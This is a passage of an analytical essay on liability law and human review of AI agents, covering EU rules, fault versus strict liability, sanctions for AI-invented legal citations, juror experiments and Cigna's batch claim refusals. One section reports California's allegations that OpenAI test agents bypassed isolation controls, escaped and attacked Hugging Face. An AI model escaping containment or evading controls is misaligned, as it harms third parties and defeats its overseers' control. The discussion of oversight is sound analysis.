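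The Directive does not cover most of the losses that worry firms. It compensates people, not companies, for death, injury, property damage and loss of data. It excludes data used for professional purposes and property used exclusively for such purposes. A family could claim if an agent wiped its photographs, but PocketOS could not have claimed for its database. A customer who lost only money could not claim either, a limit that ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) emphasises.

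For the harms it covers, the Directive makes claims easier to prove. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the defendant doesn't comply. The court must also presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. A manufacturer can rebut these presumptions, which gives it a reason to keep good logs. It can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. It can argue that the defect arose later, unless the cause was a software update under its control or the lack of a safety update.

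Claims outside the Directive depend on national law, which often requires proof of fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Under the proposal, if a deployer had failed to monitor a high-risk system as its instructions required, courts could have presumed that this failure caused the system's harmful output. A deployer that skipped human oversight would have had to disprove that link.

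*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October. The centre-right's Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. Part of the dispute concerns harm during testing, which *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links to recent incidents with agents. The Product Liability Directive exempts a manufacturer that never placed its product on the market or put it into service, so it may not cover harm by an agent that escapes from a developer's laboratory.

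### Passing the loss to a vendor or a user

A deployer sued over an agent's mistake may try to recover the money from the developer, but the developer's contract may rule this out. Gabison and Xian see a role for bargaining over who bears the loss. Developers cannot foresee every use of their agents and don't want unlimited exposure, while users often cannot find or repair a defect. Economists generally want liability to fall on whoever can avoid the accident at the lowest cost, and who that is depends on the task. Only the firm receiving an invoice can easily find out whether the goods arrived, whereas a hosting company can add a 48-hour delay to every deletion at far lower cost than its customers could watch for mistakes.

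Bargaining works less well when one side knows much more than the other. *Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) describes contracts that require a person to supervise an AI product, so that the company can deny liability if that person fails to do so. Tesla's owner's manual told drivers using Autosteer to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over immediately. When drivers or their families sued over crashes, Tesla blamed the driver, and Tschider found that this defence had defeated most of the claims.

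The defence does not always succeed. In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), a federal jury in Miami assigned the driver two-thirds of the blame for a fatal crash and Tesla one-third. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. The driver's duty to supervise reduced Tesla's share of the compensatory damages but did not free the company from liability.

An agent's approval prompt could work like the manual. If a developer can argue that the user approved the harmful command, it has less reason to make the command safe. The user has more reason to check, but may not understand what the command does. Tschider doubts that such a user has accepted the risk in any fair sense, since the assumption-of-risk defence usually requires the defendant to show that the user knew of the danger and understood its extent.

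ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will be responsible for the resulting losses. The EU Directive, in contrast, bars manufacturers from using a contract to exclude their liability to victims.

### Fault and strict liability compared

Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) is the standard economic comparison of the two rules. In its simplest case, both rules lead the injurer to take the same care. That case assumes that only the injurer can prevent the accident, victims always sue, the injurer can always pay, and courts set the right standard of care.

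In the starting case, errors cost an average of $100 per proposal and a $10 check catches 90% of them. If all the harm falls on outsiders, a firm that checks under strict liability pays $10 for the reviewer and an average of $10 in damages for the errors that get through. Under fault liability, it pays only for the reviewer, because it took reasonable care. Not checking would cost the firm $100 under either rule, so it will choose to check.

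Fault liability and strict liability differ in how much they encourage the firm to use the agent. If each proposal brings in $15 before these costs, a firm under fault liability makes $5 per proposal and will run the agent as often as it can, leaving victims with an average loss of $10 per proposal. Under strict liability the firm's costs are $20, so it stops. Stopping is better if the $15 is the whole benefit. But Herbosch (2025) points out in *Liability for AI Agents* that an AI system's benefits may go largely to people other than those who pay for it. If customers gain another $10 that the firm cannot charge for, it would be better for society if the agent kept running.

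Fault liability also depends on what a court can observe. A log shows that somebody approved an action but little about how carefully they checked it. Suppose the court accepts any approval as reasonable care, and the reviewer could instead glance at each proposal for 30 seconds, which costs 50 cents and catches 13.6% of the errors.

| Firm's choice | Cost of review | Average harm remaining | Firm pays under strict liability | Firm pays under fault liability |
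|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $0 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 30-second approval | $0.50 | $86.40 | $86.90 | $0.50 |
| Ten-minute review | $10 | $10 | $20 | $10 |

The firm chooses the ten-minute review under strict liability but the glance under fault liability, because the glance is cheaper and the court cannot tell it from the review. The result under fault liability would change if courts asked how many errors the reviewer could be expected to catch.

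*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) considers injurers who cannot pay for all the harm they cause. Suppose each action has a one in 50,000 chance of causing $5 million of harm, which again averages $100, and the $10 check still catches 90% of errors. Under strict liability, the check saves the firm money only if the firm has more than about $556,000 to lose. Under fault liability, $500,000 is enough, because a firm that checks owes nothing even for the errors it misses. If the reviewer catches only half the errors, the strict liability threshold rises to $1 million and the fault liability threshold stays at $500,000. Fault liability therefore gives a poor firm more reason to check, provided the court counts the check as adequate. A firm with less than $500,000 to lose has too little reason to check under either rule, which is one argument for compulsory insurance.

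Both rules give firms less reason to check an agent's work when victims cannot trace the harm. If an agent leaks a supplier's bank details, the supplier may never learn where a fraudster got them. If only one victim in ten can identify the firm responsible, the $10 check in the starting case saves the firm $9 in expected damages under strict liability and $10 under fault liability. Under fault liability the victim must also prove carelessness, and if half of those who identify the firm cannot, that $10 saving falls to $5. Multiplying the damages by ten would restore the incentive under strict liability, though European courts seldom award more than the victim lost.

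Htin prefers negligence, partly because strict liability might stifle open-source development and suits static products better than systems that change after release. The EU Directive partly addresses both concerns by exempting free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity and by holding manufacturers responsible for the updates they control. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

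Herbosch argues that tort law needs only targeted changes to deal with agents. For example, doctors' liability already raises similar problems of causation, because a patient might not have recovered even with proper treatment. The analogy helps with proof but does little for victims who never find out that an agent was involved.

### Statutory duties to keep a person involved

Legislators can also require oversight before anyone suffers harm. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority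 and support.

These duties rarely require a person to approve an AI system's actions in advance. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. In other high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, a deployer might comply by having a trained person monitor the system and intervene if needed.

The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an EU amendment, the Digital Omnibus, has delayed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until the relevant date, a victim cannot rely on a breach of Article 26, although a judge might still find its requirements useful when deciding what care was reasonable.

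Singapore's framework for agents, published in January 2026, is voluntary. It creates no new right to compensation, and firms remain accountable for their agents under existing law. In a dispute, the framework would be useful as evidence of what a careful firm does.

Htin describes a California bill that proposed real-time monitoring and human approval before an AI system acts on critical infrastructure. Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act instead gives a defence to companies that follow a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, so this defence does not block an injured customer's negligence claim. The defence encourages firms to document their oversight, but a well-documented check may still catch very few errors.

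### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI acknowledged in August that models undergoing cybersecurity evaluations had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

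The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

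No court has tested these allegations. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The company also says it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards.

California's suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a claim about interference with rights that the community shares. It does not plead negligence, where foreseeability is a familiar issue, so a victory would not directly establish what care a developer owes to a company its agents attack. Florida's suit against OpenAI might do more to clarify the choice between fault and strict liability, because it includes claims of both negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and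 Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). However, that case is about ChatGPT's safety for the public, not escaped agents.

The size of the penalty depends on how a court counts violations. California seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count many more violations if it found that OpenAI had repeatedly misled the public. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and seeks court orders to stop them, which could cost the company far more.

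Nobody could have approved every command that hundreds of agents issued over two days. The alleged failure was in containment and monitoring, so a win for California would mainly encourage developers to isolate their tests better and to have someone ready to respond to an alarm. It would give them less reason to have a person approve each action.

### Whether a reviewer reduces the firm's exposure

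Under strict liability, a reviewer helps the firm only by catching errors. The same is true when an agent's promise binds the firm, because an employee's approval gives the customer one more reason to rely on the promise. Under the EU Directive, a third party's mistake does not reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim. If a hospital employee carelessly approves a defective agent's proposal and a patient is hurt, the manufacturer still owes the patient full compensation, though it may be able to recover part of it from the hospital.

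In a negligence case, review can be valuable evidence of care. But an employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work, so a careless reviewer may give the victim another ground for suing the firm. Suppose an agent proposes to send one supplier's bank details to a competitor. If nobody reviews the message, the supplier has to argue that somebody should have. If a clerk sees the recipient's name and approves it anyway, the supplier can use the log to show that the firm had the information and ignored it. Gabison and Xian note that courts consider control when they decide whether vicarious liability applies, so close control may also expose the firm to liability.

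Htin argues that having a person in the loop should not by itself count as reasonable care. A deployer would be negligent if it didn't design the reviewer's work around human abilities. Reviewers might have to record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, for instance, or practise on cases where the system fails. These measures cost more than an approval button, but they would give a court better evidence to assess. Testing reviewers with planted errors would also produce such evidence. A firm whose reviewers caught 18 of 20 planted errors has better evidence of care than one with a log of 10,000 approvals.

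Even when the firm pays the damages, the reviewer may take the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls this a "moral crumple zone". The human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame and so protect its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Tschider extends the argument to legal liability and warns that the people held responsible often know the least about how the system works.

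The usual example is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The automated system failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

The case is less clear-cut than the metaphor implies. Police concluded that the driver could have avoided the crash by watching the road, so she had a chance to catch the error. Htin answers that people predictably stop paying attention when they passively watch a system that usually works, and that Uber's design relied on their attention anyway. The driver was careless, but Uber could have expected that some drivers would be.

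Uber's settlement also shows that a firm may still have to pay for harm even if it employs a human supervisor. The employee may be prosecuted, fired or publicly criticized, but seldom has enough money to compensate the victim. A customer who agrees to supervise a product gives its maker more protection, because the customer's mistake can reduce or defeat a claim against the maker. Tschider's term "liability shield" therefore describes Tesla's drivers better than it describes an accounts clerk employed by the company that deploys an agent.

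Defenders of named responsibility reply that people take review seriously only when a particular person has to answer for it. If forty bills pass through a shared queue, each clerk may assume that another has phoned the supplier. A clerk whose name is in the log no longer has that excuse, and has a reason to refuse when a manager wants the bills cleared in two minutes.

The reply is convincing when the named person has the means to do the job. Article 26 of the AI Act requires the people assigned oversight to have competence, authority and support. The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models takes the same approach. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must assign defined responsibilities for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently assuring risks, and give the people responsible enough staff,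 money, information and computing power.

For the clerk, the equivalent would be time to phone the supplier, access to the warehouse's records and permission to hold the payment. A clerk who had all three and still approved the fraudster's bill can fairly be blamed. If the firm allowed three seconds per bill and showed the clerk only the agent's summary, whoever designed the review is responsible.

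## Whether liability makes people check: evidence from law, medicine and health insurance

Most evidence on whether legal consequences make people check AI comes from systems that give advice or write drafts, not from agents that act. For example, a lawyer signs a brief that a chatbot helped to write, or a doctor reads an AI's recommendation before choosing a treatment. Both usually make fewer of these decisions a day than a clerk who approves an agent's payments, and the lawyer also faces an opponent who gains by finding mistakes. The closest match to approving an agent's actions comes from health insurance, where one insurer's software picked out claims to refuse and the insurer's doctors signed the refusals in batches.

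### Lawyers and invented citations

US lawyers are responsible for the accuracy of what they file, however they produced it. *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (Kaste, 2026) quotes Carla Wale, director of the law library at the University of Washington, as saying that lawyers have to read the cases an AI tool gives them. Invented cases are also among the easiest AI errors to catch, because a lawyer can look up a case in a legal database in a few minutes. If personal liability reliably made people check, few invented cases would reach a court.

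The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's lawsuit against an airline. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined them $5,000, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The fine was partly for their conduct after the filing, because he found that they had consciously avoided the truth and misled the court. He also attached one of the fake cases to his opinion. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, briefly loaded it as a real case.

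Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has kept a database of such cases since April 2025. It held about 1,200 in early April 2026, according to Kaste, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a total of 2,334 by 23 November. For the United States alone, *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) gives 11 cases in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in 2026 by late July. Of those 668, 405 involved people without a lawyer and 256 involved lawyers. The lawyers are the better test of liability because they can lose their licence as well as be fined, while a court can fine anyone. Their 256 cases in under seven months exceeded the 208 in all of 2025.

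US courts imposed fines in fewer than a fifth of the 2025 cases (97 of 524) and referred 59 cases to disciplinary authorities. The most common range was $1,000 to $5,000, with 37 fines, and four fines exceeded $50,000. Kaste reports that in March 2026 a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a milder penalty, in which a judge barred a lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

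A typical fine may be too small to make checking worth the cost. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 legal drafting tasks and looked up every case the models cited. The best model, a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, invented or mislabelled 1.23% of its citations, compared with 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. At the lower rate, a brief with 20 citations has about a 22% chance of containing at least one bad citation, if the errors are independent.

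Suppose an hour spent looking up all 20 citations costs $300. If courts notice half of the bad briefs and fine the lawyer $3,000 each time, the hour saves about $330 in expected fines, slightly more than it costs. If they notice one in ten, it saves $66. These figures overstate the savings because they assume a fine every time, whereas Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, found a recorded payment in only 158 of 587 US cases involving lawyers. But a suspension or a lost client can cost far more than the fine, so a lawyer with a reputation to protect has a stronger reason to check than the expected fine alone.

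Some courts have also linked the size of the penalty to the lawyer's candour. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. Leniency for candour is sensible once the error has happened, but it slightly lowers the expected penalty for skipping the check for a lawyer who expects to apologise quickly.

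Lawyers often say they had no time to check. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 US cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. Small firms have fewer people to check citations, which fits the idea that the effort of checking affects whether lawyers do it. But small practices also make up most of the American profession, which explains some of that 90%. Courts rebuked one family lawyer in four cases within 30 days, though he may have filed the later briefs before the first rebuke.

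Software can reduce the work of checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in real appeal briefs and had AI agents look for them. The best agent, running on GPT-5, caught 84.4% of the errors, but judging by its scores, about three in five of its warnings were false alarms. It caught only about half of the wrong page references. A lawyer would still have to read the flagged cases, but that is less work than reading all of them.

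Checking an agent is likely to be harder than checking a brief. Joe Patrice, senior editor of the legal news site Above the Law, told Kaste that agentic products, which offer to do a legal job from start to finish, obscure the middle steps. He says even diligent people will miss things because they took no part in the process. A clerk who approves payments also has less reason than a lawyer to fear being caught, since no judge reads the firm's payments and no opponent searches them for mistakes.

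### What the count of cases can and cannot show

The number of AI-assisted filings has also risen, so the rise in cases does not prove that sanctions fail. Sanctions are meant to reduce how often a false citation gets past the checks of the people filing. The number of cases in the database is roughly that rate multiplied by the number of filings people draft with AI and by how often a court notices the false citation and says so in a decision that Charlotin finds.

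Suppose lawyers prepare 10,000 filings with AI in one year, 1% contain a false citation, and courts notice a fifth of those. The database gains 20 cases. The next year lawyers prepare 100,000 such filings, 0.5% contain a false citation, and courts notice two-fifths of those. The database gains 200 cases, ten times as many, even though the share of filings with a false citation has halved.

AI use has grown. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that hardly any of the Santa Clara County complaints it examined from 2022 showed signs of AI drafting, compared with more than a third of those from 2026. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. More people are also going to court without a lawyer. *Pro Se Automation*, a study of federal civil cases other than prisoners' suits, puts their share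 at 16.8% in fiscal year 2025, up from a long-run level of about 11%.

Courts may also be noticing more of the errors. Currier (2026) quotes an ABA Journal report that judges have begun to admonish lawyers who fail to point out fake citations in their opponents' filings. This gives lawyers a reason to check those citations, and each fake they report can add to the count of errors.

To measure the effect of sanctions, researchers would need to know what share of lawyers' AI-assisted filings contain a false citation when filed. They would have to check a random sample themselves instead of waiting for a judge to complain. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, does not track all fake citations or all use of AI in filings. It is also hard to tell which filings used AI. The Stanford researchers found that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending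 on its settings.

Researchers could avoid that problem by sampling from all filings, whether people or AI wrote them, and comparing the error rate with the rate before ChatGPT. The agent built by Liu and colleagues also found mistakes in older briefs, so the earlier rate is not zero. An audit on this scale is feasible, since Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were hallucinated.

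Comparing states would come closer to showing cause and effect. In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that Texas has proposed a similar requirement. If false citations fell faster in Florida than in similar states without such a rule, the requirement would be the likely reason, unless Florida's lawyers had also adopted better tools.

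The same caution applies to the recent fall in cases. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. At that pace the fourth quarter would end at about 200, though late additions could raise the figure. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools, not to more careful lawyers. Some of the fall could also be because errors have become harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a federal appeals court that observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law.

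### Whether jurors reward doctors for checking or for agreeing

A lawyer can find out whether a citation is real by looking it up. A doctor who doubts an AI's advice about a dose usually can't look up the answer, and has to decide whether to overrule advice that may be better than their own judgment. Experiments with mock jurors show how people judge that decision when the patient is harmed.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment on a representative sample of about 2,000 US adults, recruited in March 2020. Each participant read one of four versions of a story in which a doctor consults an approved AI system about chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. The AI recommends either the standard dose or one five times larger, the doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient is harmed in every version. Participants then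 rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, with higher scores suggesting less liability. The analysis covers the 1,356 participants who remained after exclusions, which were mainly of people who had misunderstood the story.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so the doctors' opinions are more relevant there than a jury's would be.

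| AI's advice and the doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Larger dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Larger dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

All four groups judged a doctor more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. But the doctor who rejects standard advice also gives an unusual dose, so the harsher judgment could be a reaction to either. The second and fourth rows hold the dose constant. In both, the patient receives the larger dose and is harmed, but the AI recommended that dose in one and advised against it in the other. US adults rated the doctor higher when the AI had recommended the dose, by 1.2 points in 2020 and 0.4 points in 2023. The differences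 are the same in the first and third rows, where the patient receives the standard dose. American participants therefore gave doctors credit for following the AI's advice, but considerably less in the later sample.

Rejecting unusual advice in favor of standard care gave the doctor no comparable protection. In the later study, participants rated doctors who accepted the larger dose and doctors who rejected it about equally. Participants in the 2020 study slightly preferred the doctor who accepted it.

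A radiology experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect when the AI was right and the doctor wrong. More than 1,300 US adults read about a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, as Xi and Shroff (2025) summarise in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. In the brain bleed version, 56% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the AI had found it.

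When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results are wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to one-third (Medicine@Brown, 2025). A hospital that measures its AI's error rate may therefore help its doctors defend themselves in court.

These results give a doctor a reason to agree with the AI even when the doctor's judgement is better. If courts held doctors liable for 50% of the harms that follow agreement and 73% of those that follow disagreement, overruling the AI would have to reduce the risk of harm by almost a third before it reduced the doctor's legal risk. A doctor who could reduce the risk of harm by 20% by overruling the AI would therefore face less legal risk by following it. This threshold is only illustrative, because the share of individual participants who side with a patient is not the same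 as the chance of losing a trial.

*Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatry, found that participants were wary of the legal risk they would face if their assessment differed from the AI's. One participant also expected doctors to be blamed for trusting the AI. A doctor who fears blame either way may avoid using it.

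The chemotherapy experiments varied what the doctor decided but not how carefully the doctor had checked, so a doctor who accepted the advice after an hour with the patient's file would get the same rating as one who accepted it at a glance. Checking can still prevent harm, and Tobia and colleagues stress that this benefit could outweigh the legal advantage of accepting the advice. But a doctor who considers only how others will later judge the decision has little reason to check carefully.

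A follow-up to the radiology study, published in March 2026, found that the way AI fits into a radiologist's work influences how mock jurors see the radiologist's liability (Penn State, *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*). A hospital can therefore change its doctors' legal position by redesigning the review process. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021), a reply to the first chemotherapy study, adds that liability also influences the hospitals that adopt AI tools and the developers that make them.

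Participants in these experiments decided alone, without hearing the competing experts of a real trial, and most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them. The results may also apply less well to agents, because a clerk who wrongly holds up a payment usually causes a day's delay and an annoyed supplier, not an injury, so the pressure to agree with the agent should be weaker. The radiology result carries over better. If an automated check flags a payment as suspicious and a clerk approves it anyway, the warning will be in the log when the customer sues. Clerks therefore have a strong reason to heed warnings, including false alarms, and a firm that expects its clerks to ignore warnings has a reason not to install the check.

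### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), a ProPublica investigation, describes a legally significant review that involved hardly any checking. Cigna, a large US health insurer, used a system called PXDX to compare each test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which the company would pay. When the two did not match, the system put the claim in a batch for a company doctor to refuse. Many states expect a doctor to make such decisions on medical grounds, but Cigna's doctors could sign the refusals without opening a patient's file.

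Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters.

Cigna called the article biased and incomplete. It said the system speeds up payment for routine procedures, and that the review takes place after treatment, so nobody loses care. It has also said the software simply matches codes and is not AI. None of this contradicts the review times. A patient whose claim Cigna refuses after treatment may still have to pay the bill.

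The rule for when checking is worthwhile explains why Cigna had little reason to review claims more carefully. According to ProPublica, the company expected only about 5% of patients to appeal against a PXDX refusal. Suppose the software wrongly refuses a $400 claim. If one patient in twenty appeals and wins, the insurer pays an average of $20 per claim and keeps $380. If a doctor catches the mistake, the company loses that $380 and also has to pay for the doctor's time. The legal requirement gave Cigna a reason to get a doctor's signature, but the company stood to lose money if the doctor reviewed claims closely.

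Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of the case, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, to proceed. The judge reasoned that a health plan that leaves decisions about medical necessity to a medical director does not let an algorithm make them. A month earlier, a Minnesota judge had reasoned similarly in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, which concerns software that predicts how long a patient will need nursing care. That judge allowed the claim for breach of contract to proceed because the policy documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions. UnitedHealth denies that the software makes coverage decisions.

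An insurer could respond to such rulings by rewriting its documents instead of improving its reviews. State law can prevent that. Since January 2025, California has barred AI from deciding to refuse, delay or reduce care on grounds of medical necessity, and has required a licensed physician or other qualified professional to make those decisions. An Arizona law in force since July 2026 is stricter. It requires a medical director to review each such refusal individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on somebody else's recommendation. Neither law generally applies to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, and most Americans with insurance through a job are covered this way.

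Even the Arizona rule depends on someone checking how the doctors work, because patients usually see only a signature. ProPublica got its figures from internal company records, which a regulator could routinely demand.

PXDX was much simpler than an AI agent, but its doctors did the same job as a clerk who approves an agent's proposals in bulk. Reporters chose the case because something had gone wrong, so it is not evidence of how common such reviews are. The case is most informative about agents whose mistakes benefit the deployer, such as one that turns down refunds or closes complaints.

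### What reviewers have to answer for

Cigna's doctors were legally responsible for their decisions but seldom had to explain any particular one. Psychologists have tested whether having to explain oneself reduces automation bias. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do a simulated flying task with an automated monitor. The monitor was usually right, but sometimes it missed a problem, and a student who also failed to notice the problem made an error of omission. Sometimes it recommended an action that the instruments contradicted, and a student who followed the recommendation made an error of commission.

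Students who were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions afterwards made fewer errors of omission and commission. Having to justify other aspects of the task, such as how quickly they responded, did not have this effect. The researchers attributed errors of omission to lapses in vigilance, and errors of commission to a failure to take other information into account, combined with a belief that the automated aid had better judgement.

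Professional pilots were harder to influence. In an earlier simulator study, *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling pilots they were accountable made no clear difference. But the pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The study had only 25 pilots, and conscientious people may both feel accountable and check more, so the result does not show that a firm can make people feel accountable.

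Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the wider research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that accountability improves thinking only under fairly specific conditions. People think more carefully if they learn, before deciding, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose opinion they do not know. They tend to say what the audience wants to hear if they already know what that is, and to defend their decision if they have already made it.

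This helps to explain why liability has uneven effects. A lawyer knows before filing that a judge will care whether the citations are real, which should encourage checking. A doctor who expects jurors to favour agreement with the AI has a reason to agree with it. A clerk whose manager wants forty bills cleared by noon has a reason to work quickly, and a lawsuit two years later is a remote threat by comparison.

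A second ProPublica investigation of Cigna, published in 2024, shows how accountability for speed can compete with accountability for accuracy. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, said managers tracked how many cases doctors handled and pressed her to work faster, although she was finding mistakes in the case summaries nurses had prepared. Cigna replied that it expects thorough and independent reviews and does not let doctors rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation. If Day's account is right, reviewers immediately risked their jobs by checking properly but might never hear about errors they missed.

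Students in the flight simulator could use their instruments to prove the monitor wrong. A clerk who has no such evidence but must justify the decision later may write a better justification without making a better decision.

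## How insurers, contracts and payment rules price human approval

If a clerk approves a bad payment, a lawsuit may follow years later or never. Private arrangements can impose the cost on the firm much sooner. An insurer can raise the premium at the next renewal, a vendor's contract can settle in advance who pays for a loss, and a card network can take money back from a merchant within months. Each of these changes the share of the loss that the firm bears, and therefore how much a human check is worth to it.

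### How a policy could reward checking

In the starting case, 2% of an agent's proposals contain a $5,000 error, and a $10 review catches 90% of them. Suppose the firm buys insurance against these errors. Most policies have a deductible, the part of each loss that the firm pays itself. With a $1,000 deductible, the review saves the firm an average of $18 per proposal, which is more than its $10 cost. With a $500 deductible, it saves only $9, so the firm does better to stop reviewing.

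A premium discount can restore the incentive to review. With the $500 deductible, the insurer expects to pay out $90 per proposal without review and $9 with it. If the insurer took $40 off the premium in return for the $10 review, both sides would gain, provided the insurer could tell that the review took place.

An insurance policy's limit is the most the insurer will pay, and it matters mainly for rare disasters. If each action has a one in 50,000 chance of causing $5 million of harm, a firm with a $1 million limit bears the other $4 million, provided it has the money. A review that catches 90% of these errors then saves the firm an average of $72 per action. With a $5 million limit and no deductible, the insurer covers the whole loss, so the review saves the firm nothing.

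An exclusion removes a kind of loss from the policy. The firm then has as much reason to check the agent's actions as an uninsured firm would, though it may prefer to stop using the agent or find another insurer.

Insurers can also make a precaution a condition of cover. Some crime policies reimburse money sent to a fraudster posing as a supplier only if the firm first confirmed the new bank details by phoning a number it already had. That call would expose the fraudster's bill among the forty, and it works equally well if an agent prepared the payment.

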